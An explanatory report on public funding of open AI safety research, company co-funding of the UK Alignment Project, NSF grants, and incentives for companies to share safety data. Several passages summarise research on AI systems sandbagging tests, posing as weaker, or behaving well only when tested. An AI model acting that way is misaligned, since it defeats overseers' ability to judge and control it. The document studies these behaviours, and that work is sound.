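# Public funding of open AI safety research and incentives for companies to share safety data

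## Why companies produce too little safety research and share too little safety data

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Much of it happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and a few others). These companies also hold most of the safety-relevant data, which is what they learn about risk from testing their models, running them, and watching people try to abuse them. Economists commonly worry that companies do too little work of this kind, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the company paying for it.

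Governments and other funders can respond in two broad ways. They can pay for open research, whose methods and results anyone may read, check and use, or they can change the rules so that companies are no worse off for sharing what they know.

Nobody has measured the shortfall directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety work, and calls for more public and private research funding. The spending gap suggests that safety work gets too little money but does not prove it, so the case for a shortfall rests mostly on incentives.

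### Kinds of safety-relevant data

| Kind | Example | Who gains if the owner discloses it | What disclosure costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | How far a model can help an intruder break into a network | Customers, regulators, network defenders | Rivals learn how capable the model is; customers may take fright |
| Incidents | An AI agent deletes a client's records | Users, and any developer whose model could fail the same way | Lawsuits, regulators' attention, bad press |
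| Misuse reports | A gang uses a chatbot to write scam messages | Potential victims, and the developers the gang will try next | Privacy complaints, embarrassment, a warning to the gang |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | A form of words that gets a model past its refusals | Developers whose safeguards share the flaw | Attackers can use it until somebody fixes it |
| Protective methods | A training technique that makes refusals harder to bypass | Every developer, and the public | The loss of an advantage the owner paid for |

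The risks of sharing safety data need different remedies. An incident report mostly exposes the company that files it to legal and reputational trouble, which confidentiality or legal protection can reduce. Publishing an unfixed weakness can help attackers. Legal protection doesn't prevent that, so the remedy is to tell the people who can fix the weakness before publishing it.

Some safety information is hard to share even between friendly governments. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for exchanges among national AI safety institutes, puts detailed evaluation methods and risk estimates in a "gray area". A risk estimate about a specific misuse, for instance, might motivate a malicious actor to seek unauthorised access to the model. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing broad findings widely and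 detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies.

Each developer currently has detailed information about its own failures but not about other developers' failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, contrasts these private logs with the broader records that academics and nonprofits keep. Those records rely only on public information, which is biased and lacks detail.

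### Public goods, spillovers and private reasons for care

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that others cannot easily be kept from using. A published safety method fits this definition well, because a second developer can adopt it without taking anything from the first, and it cannot be withdrawn once published. The owner of a secret method can still keep others from using it, which is much of the appeal of secrecy. A spillover is a benefit or harm that reaches people who neither paid for the work nor were paid for it. For example, one company's accident can injure strangers or turn the public against the whole industry.

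Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that much safety research has large fixed costs that come before anyone knows whether the idea works. Companies have still put plenty of effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because it improves their products. Trout expects the shortage to be in exploratory work, such as finding ways to build systems with provable safety guarantees.

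Developers have selfish reasons to be careful. One is that they can win customers by fixing faults, such as a chatbot inventing company policies. Trout argues that this incentive works for frequent, visible failures but much less well for rare catastrophes, because buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a lucky one.

Liability is a second reason, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Trout judged in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability would plausibly bankrupt many AI startups and none of the largest listed technology firms. Even so, Trout ranks the race for market share as at least as serious a distortion as limited assets. The evidence is partly anecdotal: reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's disbanding of its team on the control of superhuman systems. There is also a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to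 have more priority. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance.)

Companies in the same industry also partly share a reputation, which gives them a reason to police each other but also to help each other keep damaging information quiet. Trout describes both effects after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. American operators realised that one company's failure could ruin them all, and they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. But when Three Mile Island's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging information about both began to come out, other plant owners pressed for a settlement that would stop the disclosures.

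### Two worked examples

Suppose a new safety method costs 10 to develop. It is worth 4 to each of five developers and 30 to the public, so its total value is 5 × 4 + 30 = 50. No developer will fund it alone, because that developer would spend 10 to gain 4.

The five companies could split the bill, since the method is worth 20 to them jointly. But three contributors would pay about 3.3 each and still come out ahead, while two would pay 5 each and lose. Up to two companies could therefore benefit without paying, and each would like to be one of them. The companies would also leave out the 30 that the method is worth to the public. If it had cost 25, they would have turned it down even as a group, though its total value of 50 would still have been twice its cost.

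A public funder that pays the full cost of 10 solves the problem, with a net gain of 40. The funder could spend less by offering a little over 6 and leaving one developer to cover the rest, but it would have to estimate what the method is worth to that developer, which has an incentive to understate the value.

Suppose a company that files an incident report suffers a loss of 6 in staff time, legal exposure and embarrassment. The report is worth 3 to each of four rivals, 12 in all, but nothing to the company itself, which already knows what happened. No company files voluntarily, so the net gain of 6 is lost.

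Four remedies are available, and they behave differently:

- A funder pays the author. Anything above 6 is enough, provided the funder can tell a useful report from padding.
- Protection lowers the cost. Say a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from stated legal consequences if they meet set conditions, cuts the cost from 6 to 1. The author still loses 1 by filing. Protection removes most of the reason for silence without supplying a reason to speak, so it needs some small reward beside it, even if only goodwill or useful advice in return.
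- Only contributors may read the pool. If all five developers have a report to file, each pays 6 and reads four reports worth 3 apiece, so each gains 12 for 6. No public money changes hands. But a company that expects only one other to join would pay 6 to read 3, and it needs at least three others before it comes out ahead. Somebody has to get the pool started. The rule also shuts out the public, outside researchers and any newcomer with nothing yet to report.
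- Silence carries a penalty. The expected fine must exceed 6, so a regulator that uncovers one hidden incident in four has to charge more than 24. A company can also escape by not looking for incidents in the first place.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports workshop participants' view that, without safe harbours, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal duties.

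### When competition raises safety spending

The private value of safety depends on the market, though the examples treat it as fixed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, can add its own safety training, and chooses how much to produce. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or fines. The provider bears none of these costs directly, and it cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

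More safety data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. If a firm's model has had *N* units of relevant safety data, accidents add *b*/*N*^β to the cost of each unit sold, where *b* is the size of the problem and β measures how fast data cures it. A firm keeps adding data until the next unit costs as much as it saves, which gives

*N* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the price of a unit of data and *A* is the profit a firm loses when its costs rise. If the provider has already supplied this much, the firm adds nothing.

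Competition affects safety spending through *A*. A firm that cuts its accident costs saves money and also takes sales from its rivals. Its rivals lose the sales it gains, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. They even spend more than would maximise profits and consumer benefit together when γ²(*m* − 1) + γ exceeds 2, where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily customers can swap one firm's product for another's. This takes at least three firms at γ = 0.9 and at least eight at γ = 0.5.

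Competition also reduces the profits that safety spending protects. Each additional firm lowers the amount of safety data that every firm aims for. Making products more similar also lowers this amount at first, then raises it once competition for customers becomes the stronger effect. With two firms, the formula's turning point is γ = 2/3. The provider has the opposite response to more firms, because one round of its training serves every client, so it gains more from that training when it has more clients. Total safety investment therefore tends to fall as firms are added while there are few, and to rise once there are many and the provider does most of the investing.

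In this model, the provider is the party that resembles a frontier developer, and it may well invest too little. Its training is a public good among its clients, but it receives only the share of the benefit that it can win in bargaining. The firms would pay it more as a group, but each negotiates alone. A subsidy to the provider or a minimum safety standard can correct this underinvestment, though a strict standard might drive the provider out of the market. Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee.

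The model covers only errors that more data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks. Its favorable finding about competition therefore applies to the failures customers notice, where Trout also expects markets to do tolerably well.

### Safety knowledge and capability knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a case where more sharing is not a clear improvement. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project then ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

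For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if each knows both teams' capabilities. The risk is highest in the last case because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

The ranking can change. When *e* and μ are both 0.5, full information is safer than private information, with a risk of 67% rather than 78%, though ignorance is still safest at 50%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of military technology, finds that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close.

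There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. These findings were exploratory, made after the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses, and the participants were not running AI companies.

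In the race model, the harm comes from companies knowing how capable their rivals are. A company can share knowledge of how to prevent failures, such as a better monitoring technique, without revealing how far its next model has progressed. Most proposals for sharing depend on this distinction between capability knowledge and safety knowledge.

It also matters whether a company only learns that it is behind or receives what the leader has. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that race through the final stretch of AI development in 18 months but would take 69 months under a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the 69-month pace. As Gan notes, real publication is partial and late, and foreign rivals read it too.

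Knowledge about safety is hard to separate from knowledge about capabilities. A safety technique can make a system more useful, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists among the reasons rival states may hold back from cooperating. Sharing test results is riskier, because a model that can find serious software flaws is probably good at much else. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a competitor who saw such results might conclude it was falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. It suggested that developers share more about whether models behave as intended, and report only whether dangerous abilities exceed high thresholds, without detailed results.

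Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab deciding whether to publish proof of a danger. Publishing lets defenders act, but a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up. The most advanced labs have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 18% of advanced labs with such proof publish it, compared with 28% of other labs, and a warning leads a rival to speed up 61% of the time. Warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident.

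This complicates the first remedy for the missing incident report, which was to pay for it. When Ding raises the reward, more labs report, but the rival also responds more often. At the higher reward in the illustration, the rival is certain to accelerate, and accident risk is higher than it would be with no warnings at all. Adding a confidential channel to defenders at the lower reward cuts acceleration after a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, and it gives a reason for confidentiality other than sparing companies embarrassment.

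### Antitrust law and trade secrets

Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition. The main American provision on agreements is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890; the European Union's is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. American courts condemn price-fixing outright and judge most other agreements by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but it becomes legally risky when it helps rivals coordinate on prices, output or release dates. Sharing a technical account of how a safeguard failed carries little of this risk. A joint decision to hold back new models until everyone has fixed the fault carries much more, even if the motive is good, because it is an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell. Private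 plaintiffs in the United States can recover three times their losses, which makes company lawyers cautious, though people disagree about how much the law actually hinders AI companies.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It needs no registration and has no expiry date, but the protection ends once the secret becomes public, and the law offers no remedy against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. Model weights (the numbers that training produces), training recipes and unpublished tests can all qualify. A developer that gives such material to competitors without a confidentiality agreement may lose its rights in it. Safety findings can contain trade secrets, since an explanation of why a safeguard failed may reveal how the company trained the model. Companies can also use claims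 of secrecy to withhold embarrassing findings, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether something is a genuine secret without seeing it. This is why companies and their critics argue over redactions. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and many AI incidents break no law.

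## The United Kingdom's Alignment Project: public grants with company co-funding

The Alignment Project funds research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests developers' models, runs the project. Its funders include governments, philanthropists, investors and four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS)), so some of the money comes from companies whose systems the researchers study.

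### Who pays

UK AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, two British public research funders, AWS and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the new total at more than £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. The announcement has no figures for the other companies, so the taxpayer-funded share can't be calculated from it.

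UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* does not list Google or Meta among its backers. Their absence is what one would expect with a public good, since they can use any published results without paying, but they may prefer to spend their safety money elsewhere.

### What the fund offers and who chooses

Grants in the first round ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and regular advice from an institute researcher. Universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent teams in any country may apply. Companies can receive venture capital in exchange for a share of ownership. Most projects should last between six months and two years. The fund covers all eligible costs but normally pays monthly in arrears, which is harder for small teams than for universities.

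Applicants first send a short outline. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers judge whether the work is relevant, feasible, new and of practical use, and whether the team can deliver it. The institute's researchers, known as research sponsors, review the outlines and then spend three or four weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their proposals. A separate panel assesses the final versions, because a sponsor who has helped write a proposal may have become its advocate.

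The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Most applications were rejected at the outline stage, which the institute's own staff reviewed. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those.

### Publication and ownership

The project does not guarantee open research. Applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, and UK AISI answered in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project. Projects with venture capital might have commercial information to protect. Research papers are an acceptable result, but so are code, prototypes and services. Recipients must send a final report to the Alignment Project's own team, but this is not peer review. Some discretion over publication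 may be reasonable, since a paper on how models evade safeguards could help attackers.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, sets the terms for projects it funds itself in its *Grant Funding Agreement*. Recipients own what they produce and can charge publishing costs to the grant, but the clauses on ownership, confidentiality and publicity do not require them to publish. DSIT gets a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use the results in support of other projects, including the right to publish them. A recipient would therefore struggle to keep a finding from the government, but the public would see it only if someone released it. Other funders may set different terms, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*.

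### The first grants

The 60 projects span eight countries and draw on fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. If they received the whole £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000. Many of the projects are theoretical. At Stanford, for example, Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

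One economics project has already produced a paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which studies how to set rules for an AI system whose goals and capabilities are both unknown. It starts from the premise that a capable system can fail a test on purpose (called sandbagging), while a weak system cannot pass a test beyond its abilities.

In the simplest example, the right action is a number θ that depends on the circumstances. If the system takes action *a*, people lose (*a* − θ)². The system has a slightly different goal and loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. People test the system and then decide which actions to allow it.

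If more capable systems have smaller biases, people can give more freedom to systems that pass harder tests. A capable system has no reason to hide its ability, and a weak, biased one can't pretend to be capable, so people do as well as if they had known the system's ability and bias. If more capable systems have larger biases, people want to restrict the strongest systems most, so a strong system poses as a weak one. The best available rule then gives every system the same permissions, regardless of its test results.

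Developers often decide how widely to deploy a model after testing what it can do. The result shows when that approach can fail, but not which of the two cases describes real models. Bergemann and colleagues call the setting oversimplified and the paper preliminary. Within weeks, other researchers were building on it in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), which uses it as the closest benchmark for a theory of agents that act repeatedly and can change their behaviour as the rules change in response.

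A second project, in Tübingen, Germany, is more experimental. It studies test awareness, a model's ability to detect when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass every safety check and still cause harm in use. The grant funds five full-time researchers for two years, and they plan to release their benchmarks, training recipes and code, according to their employer, the ELLIS Institute (2026).

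LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the most ambitious project. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act in the world as possible. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.

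A second round of grants looks doubtful for now. In February 2026 the institute planned to open applications that summer. By August it had changed the project's website to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. A gap is a problem for a fund that wants people to change fields, because someone who moves into alignment on a one-year grant soon needs another.

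### Related programmes in Britain and Canada

UK AISI has also run smaller schemes. Through its Challenge Fund, it offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which it runs with a national research council, fund work on systemic safety. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) defines this as protecting societies and their key infrastructure from AI risks, rather than making a particular model safer.

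The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, backs the Alignment Project and also has a larger programme called Safeguarded AI, for which it announced £59 million in 2024. Safeguarded AI began with a single approach, whereas the Alignment Project funds dozens. Researchers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system affects and state precisely what counts as safe, and the system would supply a computer-checkable proof that its actions meet that standard. Trout identified systems with provable guarantees as the kind of work companies would neglect, so the programme is at least directed at a suitable area for public funding.

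Canada's AI safety institute funds research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the programme is paying for four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, at up to $165,000 a year each. This is a cheap way to take part, and other small funders could do the same, because Canada benefits from the British selection process and pays only for Canadian researchers.

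### The case for public funding

Companies lack a good commercial reason to pay for much of this research. For example, a theorem about when sandbagging defeats a test is a public good, so a company that paid economists to prove it would bear the whole cost but get only a small share of the benefit.

OpenAI more or less accepts this. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company concentrates on work that needs advanced models and a lot of computing, and that in many other kinds of inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI also wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. A company that has built its products on those methods is poorly placed to pursue such ideas itself.

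OpenAI's contribution is evidence that companies will pay something for such work, perhaps for the goodwill or because they expect to use the results. But OpenAI joined a fund that governments and others had already started, with a selection process under way. Persuading several companies to set up a fund together would have been much harder.

Public grants also pay for expertise outside the companies. Governments need people who understand these systems and don't work for the firms that sell them, and five full-time researchers in Tübingen are a real addition to a small field. These experts are not always independent of the companies. Koh, for example, lists both Columbia University and Google DeepMind as affiliations, and a developer can hire anyone a grant has trained, although the published work stays public even then.

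The last part of the case is that independent researchers can check what companies claim. The grants have already paid for some of this checking. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines training a model on material about good behaviour partway through its development, a method that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published posts on earlier in the year. Outsiders can try a public method on their own models, but to check a claim about an unreleased model they need the company's permission, which a grant cannot provide.

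### Would the work have happened anyway?

A grant achieves little if it pays for research that would have been done anyway, and none of the five selection criteria covers this. Applicants had to explain in their budgets why they needed the money, but any applicant could give a plausible explanation. The Challenge Fund has an explicit condition on this, which is better in principle but just as hard to enforce.

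The extra company money let the fund award more grants. OpenAI says its contribution pays for additional projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant of £450,000, the original £15 million would have covered about 33 projects instead of 60, and OpenAI's £5.6 million covers about 12. Without OpenAI's money, some of those 12 teams might have found funding elsewhere.

The evidence on individual projects is mixed:

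- **Tübingen.** The grant covers salaries for two years of full-time work. This is the most convincing case, although the three group leaders already worked on AI safety and would presumably have studied something related.
- **Bergemann and colleagues.** Professors at Yale and MIT do not need a grant to write theory papers. But UK AISI had listed mechanism design, the economics of setting rules for people with private information, among the research questions it wanted answered. The programme may have changed which paper they wrote, which is still worth something.
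- **Stanford physics.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli have a grant to test a training method that makes it easier to predict what kind of model will result. Silverstein and a colleague had published on the method by 2022, and *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), which covers much of the same ground as the project, appeared the month before the institute announced the grant. The public money probably buys larger experiments, not the idea.
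- **LawZero.** It launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, so it would have worked on Scientist AI in any case. The grant may have allowed it to do more, or to do it sooner.

Shared funding makes the question harder still. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* also had money from Coefficient Giving, a large private funder. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), which had support from the Canadian programme, also acknowledges the German research ministry, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Each funder can list the paper as a success, though it might have appeared without any one of them.

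The institute could get a much better answer by using its own records to check what happened to the 41 proposals that reviewers shortlisted but that did not receive grants. The more of those teams that did the work anyway, the less the fund is adding. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since the panel presumably preferred the stronger proposals, but those near the cut-off should be fairly similar.

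### Can companies shape research on themselves?

The obvious objection to co-funding is that a company will favour research that suits it. It can do this without demanding a particular result, by supporting projects on distant theoretical problems and passing over those that might show its current products to be unsafe. Researchers who hope for a second grant or a job may also choose projects that suit the company.

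The selection rules offer some protection. The final panel is separate from the sponsors who helped the applicants, and the institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Recipients of DSIT money must manage their own conflicts and get the department's consent before accepting other funding for the same project, so a company cannot gain influence by secretly adding to a grant. OpenAI says its money did not affect the selection process. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant.

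However, the guidance allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". This is understandable, since Canada wants to fund Canadians and a venture investor wants to fund a business. But companies have the same right, and OpenAI's assurance covers only OpenAI. A company could leave the panel's scores untouched and still decline to fund a project it disliked.

The advisory board is another possible route. UK AISI says the board's members guide the project's "direction and research focus". They include Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI appointed to its board in 2024. Bengio is also a member, and LawZero received a grant, so the problem isn't confined to companies. The guidance gives the advisers no part in choosing grant recipients, and it would be odd to run an alignment fund without advice from people who know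 the field. Still, the institute should disclose which advisers stepped aside from which decisions.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, points out that ministers set up the institute without legislation, and that nothing requires it to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access to a model before release. The institute depends on the goodwill of companies it is supposed to examine, and some of them now help to pay for its largest grant programme. It might therefore hesitate to fund a project that would embarrass them, though there is no sign that it has.

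The Alignment Project's grants suggest that the companies have not turned it into a cheap source of product research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, manages a separate AI Safety Fund, whose grants are closer to the developers' immediate concerns. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, worth more than $5 million in total, on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. The Alignment Project has funded work that is far more abstract, although abstract work is also the least likely to embarrass anyone.

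On balance, the companies' money seems worth taking. OpenAI's fifth of the fund pays for about a dozen projects, and at least two of the grants, on test awareness and midtraining, support work that could produce unwelcome findings for developers. But it is hard to defend giving a company the right to score applications for research that may be about that company. The companies could pay into a shared fund and let the panel choose the projects, as OpenAI says it did. If they insist on scoring applications, the institute could publish their scores beside the panel's.

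## United States federal grants and the growth of private funding

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university computer science, started a grant programme for AI safety with two private funders, who had no vote on the grants. They were Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has long supplied most of Coefficient's money. NSF has not renewed the programme. Private funding has meanwhile grown quickly, and one private grant in 2026 was worth more than five times the programme's entire budget.

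### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine grants a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million contribution, a quarter of the total. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only American universities and non-profits could apply.

The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), limited the donors' role. Between three and ten outside experts usually reviewed each proposal, and NSF made the decisions. The donors could observe the process and read unsigned reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. This separates donors from funding decisions more clearly than the Alignment Project does, where each funder may score applications by its own criteria. NSF also required every grant holder to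 write a public summary of the results, which it posts unedited. A summary doesn't replace a paper, but the British government's grant terms don't require even a summary.

Applicants had to define what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which the definition would hold, and explain how they would check this. NSF refused to fund work that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. That was sensible, since companies pay for accuracy anyway. NSF also excluded work on defending against attackers, perhaps because it had a separate cybersecurity programme.

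In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. A project that ran for the full three or four years would get roughly $250,000 to $330,000 a year, enough for a small university team. Most dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids and other control systems. A Princeton team, for example, is working on software that monitors a robot's actions and intervenes when they become dangerous. Only two projects were mainly about generative models. One, at Harvard, is on mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and the other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is on checking and enforcing limits on what such systems produce.

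Trout expected companies to neglect work on provable guarantees, and much of this money funded that work. The case for some of the other grants is weaker. For example, the University of Virginia is generating rare but realistic crash scenarios to test self-driving software, but car companies already have strong reasons to find such scenarios before they sell their cars.

The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. Under the call's demanding standard, developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe to deploy and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. No frontier developer can do that for its most capable models, though it would be unfair to expect $20 million in funding to achieve this.

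### Federal money in late 2026

Congress cut NSF's budget by 3.4% for the 2026 fiscal year, to $8.75 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics. For 2027, the White House requested $4.0 billion. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $8.8 billion. In early December 2026, the House and Senate had still not agreed, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11.

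Money has also shifted within the agency. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, between 2024 and 2026, although the overall research account stayed flat. The six include the computing directorate, which ran the 2023 safety programme. The directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46% over the same period, to $901 million. Its head spoke for NSF when the agency announced its current safety-related programme, AI Forge, so future federal safety funding may well go to work that has a practical customer.

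AI Forge grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended a programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control (keeping it within limits its operators set) and robustness against attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, runs AI Forge with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing office. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) makes the familiar argument that public funding is needed because industry underfunds work on the military's AI problems, which has no immediate commercial payoff.

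Many of the 15 research challenges would matter to civilians too. One is to design tests that predict how an AI agent will behave in real use, even though a capable agent may notice it is being tested. The Tübingen group is studying a very similar problem with British funding. Another is to find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision, since many current methods find only what correlates with it.

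In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, DARPA programme manager Marge (2026) invited universities to propose projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. The smallest would have more than twice the annual budget of an average project from NSF's first round. DARPA also plans to give researchers access to frontier models and large-scale computing, which they could not buy with an ordinary grant.

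None of this research had started by August 2026, when GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first application round had closed by the end of that month. It is unclear how open the results will be. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a consultancy's summary, says participants should expect to share intellectual property with each other, preferably under open-source licences. An open-source licence would let anyone use the work, but sharing it only among participants would not. Some findings about military systems will presumably stay secret.

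The White House wants to raise CAISI's budget from about $11 million to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The increase includes $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The same budget request would cut funding for CAISI's parent agency by more than half.

Academics who need computing power can apply to the National AI Research Resource, which pools computing time, data and models from government and companies. The Action Plan called for a lasting organisation to run it, but NSF's *Super Intelligence* still lists it as a pilot, nearly three years after it began. NSF puts its total spending on AI at more than $700 million a year, which covers all kinds of AI research, including the use of AI in other sciences. The 2023 safety programme's $10 million a year would be under 1.5% of that total.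 The $5 billion that the government pledged in July 2026 is not safety money either. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the pledge is for using AI in science and that it came as total federal research funding was set to fall.

### Foundations and companies

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit launched the month before. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks this into $108 million of base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The organisation plans to use AI to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment, and will pass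 a small part of the money to other researchers. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It is Resolution's only funder for now, so Resolution would be badly hurt if Coefficient changed its mind.

Other private grants are smaller but still large by NSF's standards. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments made in 2025 to the safety research non-profit by Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and others. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, also funds universities directly. Its 2026 call on interpretability offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. These grants are about the same size as NSF's and go to similar people.

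Companies have given less. The Frontier Model Forum, which also runs an agreement for sharing risk information among its members, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists paid for it. Two months later OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for work on controlling superhuman systems. OpenAI also contributed to the Alignment Project in 2026.

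| Year | Programme or recipient | Amount | Kind of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | Two yearly budgets of $10 million, for grants of up to four years |
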